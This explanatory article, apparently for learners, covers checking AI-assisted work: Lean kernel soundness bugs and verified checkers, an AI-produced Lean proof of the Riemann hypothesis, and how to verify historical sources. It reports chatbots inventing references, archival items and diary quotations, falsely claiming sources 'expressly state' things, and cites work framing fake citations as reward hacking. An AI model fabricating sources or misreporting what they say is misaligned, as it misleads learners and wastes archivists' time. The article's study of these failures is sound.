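On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an incorrect, AI-assisted "disproof" of the conjecture. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did an independent checker called nanoda. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. A proof could include an invalid expression there and use it to derive a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the same method could have "proved" anything.

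Nanoda did check the part that the kernel skipped. But Kumar's repository used a week-old version with an unrelated bug, which happened to make it wrongly accept the hidden expression. Nanoda's developer had already fixed that bug. Lean's developers had a fix for the kernel an hour after receiving a report of the problem.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, was unimpressed by the second checker. He wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. The researcher found these mistakes by deliberately searching for bugs, not in proofs that anyone had relied on,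 but they suggest that a second checker is useful. Paulson also pointed out that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had bugs of this kind.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug outside Lean's kernel. The bug, which has since been fixed, made Lean's editor show a bogus proof as checked.

One response to bugs in proof checkers has been to use more checkers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that a public collection now has 36 of them. Since October 2026, Lean has come with a command that checks a proof with the official kernel and four other checkers. Separate checkers help most when they don't share mistakes. In July, one of the four, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the kernel's design.

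The other response has been to prove that a checker works. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, supervised Claude as it wrote a checker called con-leche and a proof that con-leche cannot accept a contradiction. The proof assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is free of contradictions. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

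The software that turns con-leche into a runnable program could still have a bug. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and used another tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same procedure. A false proof would probably pass both checkers only if each language's software had a separate bug that let it through. The reasoning is still somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct. But this would matter only if a bug in the official kernel had happened to hide an error in that proof.

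Breitner says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. For a student with a homework proof, a misstated theorem is a much more likely problem than a bug in Lean's kernel.

### The Riemann hypothesis proof

The Riemann hypothesis is that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that this gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from its expected value. For example, the standard estimate for the number of primes below one million is about 78,628, and the true number is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error at one million must be less than about 550, and a similar limit applies to every larger number.

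The proof that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released on 20 November 2026 consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it against all four of Buzzard's questions:

| Question | What they found |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | It was part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. |
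| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof. |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem proved is exactly Mathlib's statement. |
| Is the proof valid? | The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers accepted it. |

People had to judge only the first row for themselves, which was unusually easy here because the statement came from Mathlib rather than from Alpöge's code. Nobody had to read the 17 million lines to certify the theorem. Most learners couldn't repeat these checks on their own computers, but they don't have to rely on Anthropic's word, since dozens of other people compiled the code.

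Even so, a supposed debunking of the proof spread online, as *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) describes. A learner who sees such a claim can ask which of the four checks supposedly failed. Complaints that the proof is too long or unreadable may be fair, but they don't show that it is wrong.

Experts do not yet understand the Riemann proof. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three AI-assisted results from the same day by how well mathematicians had "digested" them. A result about the Euler equations of fluid flow comes first because it has a readable proof as well as a Lean version. A result about the related Navier–Stokes equations comes second. Its general strategy is clear, but the paper still needs work. The Riemann proof comes last because it exists only in Lean.

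Alpöge has said that he is not an expert in some of the mathematics the proof uses, and that he intends to understand it and write it up properly. Others have started to map the argument. The RH atlas's *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components and links each step to the code.

On the same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a conventional proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which includes the original. Alessandro Masullo had written the 940-page draft without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Vakil had planned to wait another year and that another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had already been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models.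 He said Masullo would have to resolve these before mathematicians could accept the proof (IANS, 2026).

At ten pages a day, an expert could read Masullo's draft in about three months, and could ask its author to explain any step. Parts of it may be valuable even if the whole proof fails, but nobody knows yet whether it proves the hypothesis. Alpöge's proof shows that the hypothesis is true, but mathematicians can't yet explain the argument to one another. The Lean proof is the better source for someone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true. A student who wants to learn number theory would get little from its code and would be better off with a textbook.

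### What a learner still takes on trust

According to the Lean Language Reference, even after a successful check with comparator, the user still relies on the soundness of Lean's logic, the kernel, comparator itself, the sandbox, and the formal statement in the trusted file. Using several kernels reduces the reliance on any single kernel.

Hales discusses whether the logic is sound. In 1901 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the set theory of the time by considering the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If that set is a member of itself, it isn't, and if it isn't, it is. Mathematicians found two ways to avoid the problem. One was to restrict which sets can exist, which led to modern set theory. The other was type theory, which makes Russell's set impossible to write down.

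Lean's logic is a form of type theory. Hales cites work from 1997 showing how to translate ordinary set theory into a type theory closely related to Lean's, and how to translate a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra assumptions about very large sets. Trusting Lean's logic is therefore not very different from trusting the foundations of ordinary mathematics.

Millions of lines of other people's proofs depend on the same logic and kernels, so someone would probably notice a serious fault in either. But when a student asks a model to formalise a homework problem, the student may be the only person who ever reads the formal statement. Running Lean is a delegated check even when the student does it, but the student can check the statement by reading it.

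Students can learn to read formal statements without becoming experts in Lean. Taylor, a research mathematician with little programming experience, took a Lean course in 2025 and was by his own account probably the worst student in the class. About 10 hours of classes were still enough for him to check later that models had formalised his papers correctly. He already knew what his own theorems were supposed to say, which a student may not, but a typical homework statement is only one line long.

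### Why a certified proof may not explain anything

Lean can verify a proof that gives the reader no idea why the theorem is true. For example, a short Lean proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n² (as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9) uses induction and leaves the algebra to an automatic tactic. A student could get a model to write this proof, see that Lean accepts it, and learn almost nothing.

A drawing is more helpful than Lean's certificate for understanding why consecutive odd numbers starting from 1 add up to a square. Adding 7 dots in an L shape along two sides of a 3 × 3 square of dots makes a 4 × 4 square, and each odd number is the right size to extend the previous square in this way. A student who understands this might wonder about even numbers next and find that 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 dots make a 3 × 4 rectangle. Lean can also certify the formula for even numbers, but a student wouldn't get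 the idea of looking for that formula from the certificate for the odd numbers.

Avigad and colleagues make a similar argument about research. They think Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem probably have little lasting value, since nobody seriously doubted the theorem. In their view, formal proofs are worth having mainly when people can use them to do more mathematics and understand it better. Buzzard is continuing his project to formalise a more modern proof of the theorem.

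Writing Lean code by hand can help people understand a theorem. Taylor says that formalising a result to Mathlib's standard gives perhaps the deepest understanding of it, because it requires finding the best way to state the result and the most efficient way to prove it. When he only wants to confirm quickly that something is correct, he lets a model write the code.

Students mostly study theorems that mathematicians have already proved, so another computer-checked proof of Pythagoras' theorem is of little use to them. They more often need to know whether their own proof is correct.

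### LeanTutor and checking students' own proofs

*LeanTutor* (Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for students who don't know Lean. The student writes a proof in ordinary language, and a model translates it into Lean one step at a time. If Lean accepts a step, the system moves on to the next. If Lean reports an error, a model suggests 12 possible next steps, and the system keeps those Lean accepts and searches for a way to finish the proof. Another part of the system uses the result to write a hint.

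The researchers tested the design on facts about whole numbers from the Natural Number Game. They wrote 225 correct proofs and made 146 incorrect ones by deleting a step near the end. The translation was the weak point:

| | Correct translations of single steps | Correct translations of whole valid proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Without a model solution | 32.9% | 6.7% |
| With a model solution | 56.8% | 18.0% |

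The chance of an error grows with the number of steps in a proof, as it does with the number of claims in an answer. If each step has a 56.8% chance of being correct and errors are independent, a three-step proof has about an 18% chance of being entirely correct. Translating the whole proof at once worked better for complete proofs, with 26.7% correct when the model had a solution to refer to, but worse for single steps.

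These errors matter because the system can't distinguish a student's mistake from a mistake in the translation. When Lean rejects a step, the system treats the step as wrong, so a student with a valid proof could receive a hint about how to fix it. That could be worse than no feedback for a student still learning what a proof is.

Today's models would probably achieve much higher translation rates. Patel and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and all their experiments cost less than four dollars in total. Taylor reports that more than a dozen people in his research community have now verified their own papers in Lean with AI's help, and those proofs are much harder than proofs of facts about adding whole numbers.

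A stronger model could cause the opposite problem. If a student leaves out a necessary step, a capable model may fill the gap while translating, and Lean will then accept a proof that the student didn't write. Translating one step at a time should make this less likely but can't rule it out. Before using a tutor like this with a class, a teacher could give it a few proofs with known gaps and see how many it accepts.

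## Checking whether a historical source exists and says what is claimed

History has no equivalent of Lean, but when a model cites a source for a claim, a learner can often check whether the source exists and supports the claim. This mostly requires patience and access to a library website.

Suppose a student asks a model about July 1914, and it answers that on 6 July the German chancellor telegraphed Vienna to promise support "under all circumstances", because German leaders feared Russia's growing strength.

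### Checking a source in seven steps

1. Split the answer into single claims. Here there are three: the chancellor sent a telegram to Vienna on 6 July, it contained the words "under all circumstances", and fear of Russia was the reason for it.
2. Find the source for each claim. If the answer doesn't name one, the student can ask for an author, title, date and page number. The telegram is the source for its own date and wording. The claim about fear has no source yet, and no single document is likely to settle it.
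3. Look for the source in a library or archive catalogue. WorldCat is free and covers thousands of libraries, and most large archives have their own online catalogue. The telegram is in *Outbreak of the World War*, a 1924 English edition of German documents collected by Karl Kautsky.
4. Open the source. Many books of that age are free to read online, and a public library can often borrow a newer one from elsewhere. If the only copy is in a distant archive, the student can email the archivist or look for a historian who quotes it.
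5. Compare the wording, and read what comes before and after. The chancellor wrote that the Kaiser would stand by Austria-Hungary, as their alliance and old friendship required. The words "under all circumstances" aren't there. Just before the promise, the chancellor wrote that the Kaiser could not take a position on Austria-Hungary's dispute with Serbia. If a source has no published translation, a student can still look for names, dates and numbers, and get the gist of a passage from a translation program.
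6. Ask who made the source, when and why. An encyclopedia usually has enough to answer this. The chancellor was writing to Germany's ambassador in Vienna the day after the Kaiser had met Austria-Hungary's ambassador, and wanted to reassure an ally. The telegram is therefore good evidence of what Germany promised and weaker evidence of what its leaders feared.
7. Look for corroboration from a source that doesn't depend on the first. Austria-Hungary's ambassador in Berlin sent Vienna separate reports of the promise. A website that quotes the chancellor's telegram adds nothing, because it relies on the same document.

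After these checks, the student can keep the date and the promise but has to drop the quotation, and still has no evidence for the motive. Few learners will check every sentence this thoroughly, and an encyclopedia is enough for a well-known date. The full procedure is for claims that matter to the learner's purpose and for quotations, which are easy to get slightly wrong.

### Invented documents in archives and journals

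Checking a catalogue matters because some of the sources that models name do not exist. Many historians of war use the archives of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC's *Important notice* says that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents, and even platforms. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* gives two examples, the "Journal of International Relief" and the "International Humanitarian Digital Repository". The ICRC recommends starting from its online catalogue or from published scholarly works that cite its archives.

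The notice also claims that chatbots cannot indicate that no information exists. That is too strong for current models, some of which do indicate when they have no answer.

Invented documents waste archivists' time as well as learners'. In December 2025, Vergano reported a Library of Virginia staff estimate that 15% of the reference questions the library received by email were ChatGPT-generated. Only some of these questions contained false references. In a 2026 blog post, the library described a growing number of queries citing non-existent materials, including historical documents that a chatbot had wrongly said were in its collections. The library planned to limit the time its staff spend on such searches. A learner who writes to an archive should search its catalogue first and mention that the reference came from a chatbot.

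McQuirter (2026) reports in *AI for Archival Research?* that chatbots point researchers to the Hagley Museum and Library in Delaware, which those researchers might not have noticed before. But the chatbots list non-existent items alongside real new ones that the staff have not processed yet. A learner could fail to find either kind.

Some journals have responded with rules for authors. On 12 October 2026 the Chinese history journal *Shilin* forbade authors to use AI to forge documents or invent the origin of historical material, according to *人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻). The ban covers using AI-generated references without verifying them, so an author can break it through carelessness alone. *Shilin* also bars authors from using AI to create, restore or colour historical photographs, maps and archive images used as evidence, and may ask for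 the original scans.

Two days earlier, the engineering journal *Science Technology and Engineering* had published a broader definition of a forged reference. The definition includes a real source that doesn't contain what the author cites it for, and a reference copied from someone else's work as if the author had read the original. A learner who copies references from a chatbot without opening them risks doing both.

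Peer review doesn't reliably catch invented references. *HALLMARK* (2026) cites an audit that found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. That is a small share, but it means that a reference in a published bibliography doesn't prove that the source exists. A Google Scholar entry doesn't prove it either, because some entries are based only on other papers' reference lists.

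### How often models invent references

Models invent references partly because they learned to produce plausible text, which is also why they invent birthdays. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) suggests that they also do it because a false citation looks as good as a real one to any grader who doesn't look it up.

The rates vary widely between tests, and the table gives results from three studies. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes the earliest study, from 2023. For *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 passages and asked models to supply it. For *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tested the web addresses cited by models with search.

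| Models | Web search? | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | Invented references on 42 topics | 55% |
| GPT-4 | No | Invented references on 42 topics | 18% |
| Five models released in 2026 | No | Invented biomedical references | 35.3% |
| Ten models and agents in use by 2025 | Yes | Web addresses with no sign of ever having existed | 3–13% |
| Three models from 2025 | Yes | Links in answers to history questions that did not open | 8.3% |

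Topaz and colleagues set a harder task, so the table does not show that models got worse between GPT-4 and 2026. Of their 69 passages, 50 came from places where a published paper had contained a fabricated reference. The 26 models they tested invented a reference for between 10.2% and 98.4% of requests. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, but it declined to give a reference 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the references it did give were invented. Declining is still a much better way to fail, because the learner doesn't waste time looking for a reference that doesn't exist.

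A reference can also be partly invented. When the models in this test named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal and year were nearly always right, but the full list of authors was right only 51.7% of the time. The wrong lists usually had a real first author and invented co-authors. In the 2023 study, many invented references instead combined real authors with a fictitious title. A learner should therefore search for the title first, because finding that the author exists, or even works on the subject, is very little evidence that the reference is real.

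Search reduces the number of invented citations but doesn't eliminate them. The 8.3% for history was about average for the 32 fields that Rao and colleagues tested, which ranged from 5.4% for business to 11.4% for theology. The rate also varied by model, from 3.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 10.1% for GPT-5.1. When the researchers gave the three models a tool for testing their own links, the share of dead links fell below 1%. Current models are better at using tools and probably test more of their links unprompted.

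A model with search switched on doesn't always use it. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), a study of questions about mental health, gpt-5.4-mini searched the web for 50.3% of requests and answered the others at length without citations. An answer with no links probably came from memory, so its references need more checking.

None of these studies measured references to archival documents. The rate for those could well be higher, since a letter held in only one archive has rarely appeared in training text.

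### Real sources that do not support the claim

A learner who checks only that a source is in a catalogue can still end up with one that doesn't support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) measures existence and support separately in AI answers to biomedical research questions. Nearly all the papers that DeepSeek-V4 cited existed. One AI judge found that 41.2% of them fully supported the claim, 45.8% partly supported it, and 13.1% were the wrong paper. A second judge put the share of wrong papers at 7.6%. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so the percentages are rough, but partial support seems to be common. In history, a typical case would be an answer that claims a minister approved a plan but cites a letter showing only that the minister knew of it.

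A chatbot can wrongly confirm that a page supports a claim, even when the page is pasted into the chat. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested GPT-5 on legal citations that researchers had altered, for instance by changing a page number. In about two-thirds of the cases where GPT-5 missed the alteration, it wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that wasn't there. One of these pages was about competition among casinos in Atlantic City, and GPT-5 attributed to it a sentence about how to judge a misrepresentation.

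Comparing the quotation with the source directly is safer and often quicker. A learner can search a web page or searchable scan for a distinctive phrase from the quotation. If nothing comes up, it's worth reading the page before calling the quotation false, because software often misreads old print, and a translator may have chosen different words.

Asking a chatbot to repair a bad reference carries a similar risk. *CiteAnchor* (2026) includes a test with citations so garbled that nobody could identify a source for them. The right response was to flag the problem and offer no correction, but GPT-5.6 Luna, with web search, did this for only 31.0% of these citations. A learner should look up any replacement as if it were a new reference.

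### How historians and fact checkers judge a source

Asking who made a source and looking for corroboration are habits that the Stanford psychologist Sam Wineburg identified in historians. In research published in 1991, Wineburg had historians and secondary-school students think aloud as they read documents about the Battle of Lexington, where the American Revolutionary War began in 1775. The historians did three things that the students did much less often:

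- Sourcing means looking at who wrote a document, when and for what purpose before reading it. American militiamen swore that the British had fired first, but they did so a few days later, when their leaders wanted to win over opinion in Britain.
- Corroboration means comparing documents with one another. A British officer wrote in a diary that the Americans had fired first.
- Contextualisation means placing a document in its time and circumstances. For example, a historian might ask what anyone on the green could have seen in the early morning light.

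Research cited in *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) found that mathematicians deliberately ignored a paper's author as a distraction, while historians speculated about who the author was and what they represented. This difference fits what each needs to check, since a proof is equally valid whoever wrote it.

Wineburg and McGrew's study showed that historians' habits don't always carry over to the web. They watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates use live websites. In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two similarly named American doctors' groups. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians is a small group that broke away over adoption by same-sex couples. In another task, they judged a minimum-wage website that a public relations firm for the restaurant industry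 had set up. In the last, they tried to find out who had paid for a lawsuit.

| Average score | Fact checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the College's site (out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Finding who was behind the wage site, before any hint (out of 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Finding who paid for the lawsuit (out of 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The fact checkers did better because they left the College's page after an average of 32 seconds and opened other tabs to find out what other people said about the group. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. Most historians and students read vertically, meaning that they stayed on the page and judged it by its contents. Two historians and nine students never left the page. Of the students, 60% chose the College as the more reliable of the two groups.

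Seven of the ten historians mentioned the list of references under the College's article, mostly as a reason to trust it. But the ten references included two news blogs, an online dictionary and an advocacy group. If professional historians can be reassured by references they haven't opened, a learner reading an AI-generated answer can be too.

Going straight to a primary source can also waste time. One historian in the lawsuit task spent nearly three minutes on the original court document, which didn't include the name of the person who paid. A fact checker found the name through Wikipedia in 50 seconds and then confirmed it in the *Washington Post*. The students were the fastest group on this task, but many relied on partisan websites.

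The study was small and timed, and it used modern political topics, so the historians were working outside their specialities. In Stanford News' *Stanford scholars observe 'experts' to see how they evaluate the credibility* (2017), Wineburg suggested that scepticism may be more useful online than knowledge or old-fashioned research skills. That is encouraging for learners, who can open another tab without any training in history.

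Lateral reading with a chatbot means leaving the conversation and looking up each source the chatbot names. The learner should also skip any AI summary at the top of the search results, since that is another generated answer.

### Jordan Sand's diary test

*AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (Sand, 2026) describes a case in which most of the usual checks were unavailable. Sand teaches Japanese history at Georgetown University and gives students a paragraph from the wartime diary of a 16-year-old girl, Setsuko S. She lived in the Japanese countryside, went to school and worked in an aeroplane factory. Her family privately printed the diary in 2019. Sand translated the paragraph, and it is not online.

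The entry, dated 20 August 1944, is about the island of Saipan, which American forces had captured more than a month earlier. Setsuko, who was not there, was responding to a Japanese newspaper's version of an American report that civilians on the island had killed themselves. She admired them and hoped to be no weaker than the women who had died.

In spring 2026, a strange misquotation in a student's paper made Sand wonder whether a chatbot had acquired the translation. Sand asked Google's Gemini Pro, the standard version of ChatGPT, and DeepSeek what Setsuko S. said about Saipan in her diary.

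Gemini replied that she was a typist for a company on Saipan and summarised a diary of the battle. It gave the opening words as "Now begins our cave life" and described a shift from pride and duty to "profound disillusionment", which is nearly the opposite of what she wrote. ChatGPT made up several lines of quotation and called the diary "one of the most frequently cited". When Sand asked for sources, both added detail to their inventions. DeepSeek replied that it knew of no "widely known public records or verifiable historical sources" for the diary.

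Both invented diaries put Setsuko in the middle of the battle. Sand thinks this is because most English texts that connect Japan with Saipan are about the battle, so the chatbots used the most common story. A learner who compared the two diaries might have taken their agreement as corroboration, but the chatbots were probably drawing on the same popular accounts.

A learner who knew no Japanese could still have caught part of Gemini's invention. A quick search led Sand to the source of the "cave life" line, the diary of an unidentified Japanese soldier, which popular accounts of the battle often quote. Searching for ChatGPT's false quotations would have been less useful, because it would presumably have found nothing, as would a search for Setsuko's real words.

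DeepSeek gave the best answer because it didn't invent anything. But a learner who concluded from it that Setsuko left no diary would have been wrong.

Sand suspects that making things up is fundamental to how chatbots work, but hesitates to generalize from one quick test. DeepSeek's answer, and the models that decline to give references or admit that they can't prove a claim, suggest that it is not inevitable. The test does show that in 2026 two popular chatbots still made up a primary source when asked about one they had never seen.

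### When a search finds nothing

Finding a document shows that it exists, but not that it is genuine. A forger had written the "Hitler diaries" that the German magazine *Stern* bought in 1983. Historians therefore also ask about provenance, the record of where a source came from and who has held it.

Failing to find a document does not prove that the model invented it. The document may be uncatalogued, closed to the public or privately owned, like Setsuko's diary. In mathematics, a failed check can be conclusive. Substituting x = 2 into x³ = x gives 8 on one side and 2 on the other, so if the arithmetic is right, 2 is not a solution. The equation contains everything needed for the test, whereas a catalogue search works only if somebody has recorded the document.

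The more complete the catalogue, the more likely it is that a book missing from it was invented. Suppose a model gives 100 references to published books, of which 80 are real and 20 are invented. If the catalogue lists 95% of real books, the learner will find 76 of the references. The 24 missing ones will be 4 real books and 20 invented ones, so a missing book has an 83% chance of being invented.

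Suppose an AI cites 100 letters, 80 of them real, from an archive whose catalogue describes only a quarter of its letters individually. A learner who searches the catalogue will find 20 of the cited letters. Of the 80 that are missing, 60 are real, so a missing letter has only a 25% chance of being invented. In mathematics, a learner can check a solution by substituting it into the equation. Every correct solution passes this check, so any that fails is wrong.

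Published articles can be hard to find too. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, asked five AI tools to find articles mentioning the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern. The researchers already had a list of 102. Together the tools named 57 of them and missed 45 real articles. A university library login raised one tool's total from 42 to 82 and another's from 15 to 79. Some older articles were online only as scanned images, so a text search could not find words inside them.

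Archival sources are even harder to check. Hindi (2026), in *As AI changes archivists’ work, U-M is helping guide the future*, notes that they don't always appear in a simple keyword search. Catalogues often describe a whole box or file in one line, without listing the letters inside.

Even careful checking can leave a reference in doubt. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), researchers searched by hand for 35 generated references that an automatic search could not settle. They found that 16 were invented and 4 were real, but could not decide about the other 15. Treating every failed match as an invention can be unfair to authors. The AI conference ICLR used an automatic reference checker in 2026 and, according to *HALLMARK*, reported a significant rate of false alarms.

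A learner who finds nothing can work through the possible reasons:

| Possible reason | What to try |
|---|---|
| The model got a detail wrong | Search for the title alone, then for the author and year |
| The article is behind a paywall or exists only as a scan | Log in through a library and browse the journal's contents page |
| The catalogue doesn't list single documents | Look up the collection or file, then ask the archivist |
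| The document is in another archive | See where historians' footnotes place it |
| The document is closed or unprocessed | Look for an opening date in the catalogue, or ask the archive |
| A link no longer works | Look for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages |

A learner may be unable to open a source that is real. In Rao and colleagues' test, about 10% of the links that OpenAI's deep research tool gave did not open, but roughly two-thirds of those pages had once existed. Ordinary records can also be closed to the public. The returns of the 1921 census of England and Wales had survived, but a learner could not look up a household in them until January 2022.

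A failed search can be nearly as decisive as a failed substitution in mathematics when the learner has a complete list to check against. If a reference gives pages 34 to 50 of a journal volume, and the contents page shows a different article there, the reference is wrong as written. It is also wrong if its identifier leads to a different work. In Topaz and colleagues' test, one model gave the title of a real heart disease study with the identifier of an orthodontics paper.

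Even then, the article may exist in another volume or under another number, as that study did. A student can often prove that an equation has no other solutions by factorising it, but there is no similar way to prove that a historical letter doesn't exist, because it might be in someone's home. A learner who has searched the reasonable places should describe the source as unconfirmed and leave it out of an essay, without claiming that it is fake.

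## Judging historical accounts that no single document settles

A historical account can mislead even when every source in it exists and every fact is right. Here are two short accounts of how Germany and Russia came to be at war in 1914:

- Russia ordered its whole army to mobilise on 30 July. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August.
- Germany promised on 6 July to stand by Austria-Hungary. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and Russia, which supported Serbia, ordered its whole army to mobilise two days later.

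In the first account, Germany seems to be reacting to Russia, and in the second, Russia seems to be reacting to Germany's ally. A student who looked up every date would find no mistake in either. The accounts differ in where they start and what they leave out.

Claims about causes, motives and significance are also hard to settle with a document. Calling the German promise a cause of the war implies that events would probably have gone differently without it, which nobody can test. People hide their motives, or don't fully know them. The promise's significance depends partly on what a historian compares it with.

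### How historians argue from incomplete evidence

Historians usually approach such questions by asking what evidence each explanation would lead them to expect, and which explanation best fits the evidence that survives. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. The table applies this method to why German leaders accepted the risk of a wider war.

| Explanation | Evidence that fits it | A reason for doubt |
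|---|---|---|
| They feared Russia's growing strength | Kurt Riezler, an adviser to the chancellor, has a diary entry for 7 July in which the chancellor calls Russia an ever heavier nightmare | Riezler may have rewritten his July entries later |
| They wanted Germany to dominate Europe | A government memorandum of September 1914 planned annexations and a German-led economic union | It dates from after the war had begun |
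| They expected only a local war against Serbia | The Kaiser left for his usual summer cruise on 6 July | Staying at home might have alarmed other countries |

The German historian Fritz Fischer, whose 1961 book started a long dispute, gave great weight to the September memorandum. Critics replied that it shows what German leaders wanted once they were fighting, which may not be why they took the risk in July.

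Historians can disagree like this without anyone reasoning badly. Three historians might consider only two possible main motives, fear and ambition. The first starts out thinking the two are equally likely, and that Riezler's entry is four times as likely to exist if the main motive was fear. This historian ends up 80% confident that it was fear. The second starts from the same position but distrusts the diary, because the July entries are on loose sheets and later ones are in notebooks. If this historian thinks the entry is only one and a half times as likely under fear, they end up 60% confident that it was fear. The third trusts the diary as much as the first does, but starts at 20% because of Germany's ambitions before 1914, and ends at 50%.

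Real historians rarely attach numbers to their judgements and have no agreed formula for weighing the evidence. The same leaders could also have been both afraid and ambitious. In *Philosophy of History and Historiography*, Kuukkanen (2026) lists how to evaluate rival explanations among the basic questions that philosophers ask about the study of history. Narrativist philosophers shifted attention from explanation to how historians turn the past into a meaningful story, including how they decide where it begins.

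The evidence does rule out some accounts. Anyone who claims that Germany gave Austria-Hungary no encouragement has to explain away the chancellor's telegram.

### Near-perfect marks on a Polish school exam

Current models write this kind of argument well enough to pass school exams easily. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the history papers from the Polish school-leaving exam, the Matura, from 2023 to 2025. Each paper has short questions about texts, maps, photographs and tables, followed by an essay. Each model answered every question three times. The marking followed the official scheme, and an experienced examiner checked the marks.

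Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, compared with 44.1% for the students who took the exam. Even the weakest model did better than about 94% of students.

When the models did fail, they often considered what a source described but not who wrote it or when. One question from 2024 required putting sources in chronological order. Six of the eight models compared what the sources described instead, and got the question wrong on every attempt. Someone making the same mistake might place a 1920 schoolbook before a 1916 letter because the schoolbook describes 1914.

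The other common failure was to name the right people or ideas but put them in the wrong period or order. This happened most with questions about communist Poland.

The essay marks barely reflected whether a model argued the right side. Some topics called for an argument against a given claim, but the models tended to agree with the claim anyway. GPT-5.4 argued against it in 33.3% of its attempts, compared with 77.8% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model. Essays that argued the wrong side averaged 14.68 points out of 15, and those that argued the right side averaged 14.69. A learner impressed by a fluent essay might not notice that it argues the wrong side.

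### A specialist test on China's imperial examinations

Models do much worse on a narrower subject with stricter marking. For more than 1,300 years, China selected officials by examination. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, had historians write 400 questions about that system, with 10,891 marking criteria, about 27 per question. Some questions ask for the meaning of a term, some for facts, such as how entrance inspections prevented cheating, and some for a reasoned discussion. Others ask the model to write an essay as a candidate of the time would have.

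On the first three types, which involved explaining the examination system, the best of 18 models, Qwen3-235B, scored 28.1 out of 100, and GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning scored 14.1. But Qwen3-Max scored 87.1 on the fourth type, which involved imitating a candidate's essay.

The models were weakest at reconciling conflicting views. Most met between 2% and 12% of the criteria for this skill, and the best met 23%. Only 97 of the 10,891 criteria tested it, so these percentages are rough.

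The score measures how many of the expected points an answer included, with deductions for serious errors. A short, accurate answer could therefore score badly, and a score of 28 does not mean that 72% of the answer was false. Gao and colleagues also tested about 20 history professors and doctoral students. The best models were competitive with them on reasoning and on the period essays, but fell far behind historians who could consult reference works at explaining terms and stating facts. Newer models with web search may have narrowed that gap, although attaching a search system to the tested models often didn't help because it retrieved poor material.

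### Why a high exam score says little about obscure questions

The two tests used different models, subjects and marking, so the difference between 96.6 and 28.1 does not measure how much harder obscure history is. Even so, there are good reasons not to apply the Polish marks to a question about, for example, a strike in one small town.

As with obscure birthdays, a model is more likely to be wrong about a strike that few people have written about than about topics found in every school textbook. On the Polish exam, six of the eight models scored between 2.3 and 10.8 percentage points lower on Polish history than on world history, though the two best models showed almost no gap. Models probably make more mistakes about the history of a single town, which is more obscure than Polish history.

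The exam papers and official answers are also online, so some models may have trained on them. Trzoss and colleagues doubt that memorisation explains much, since scores varied little between years and models still failed the hardest questions.

A high exam mark is also weaker evidence about a model than about a student. Examiners design questions to sort people, and a student who does well can usually handle related work. In the Polish exam, the questions students found hardest often combined a picture with a text, but the models did best on that kind of question and had weak points elsewhere.

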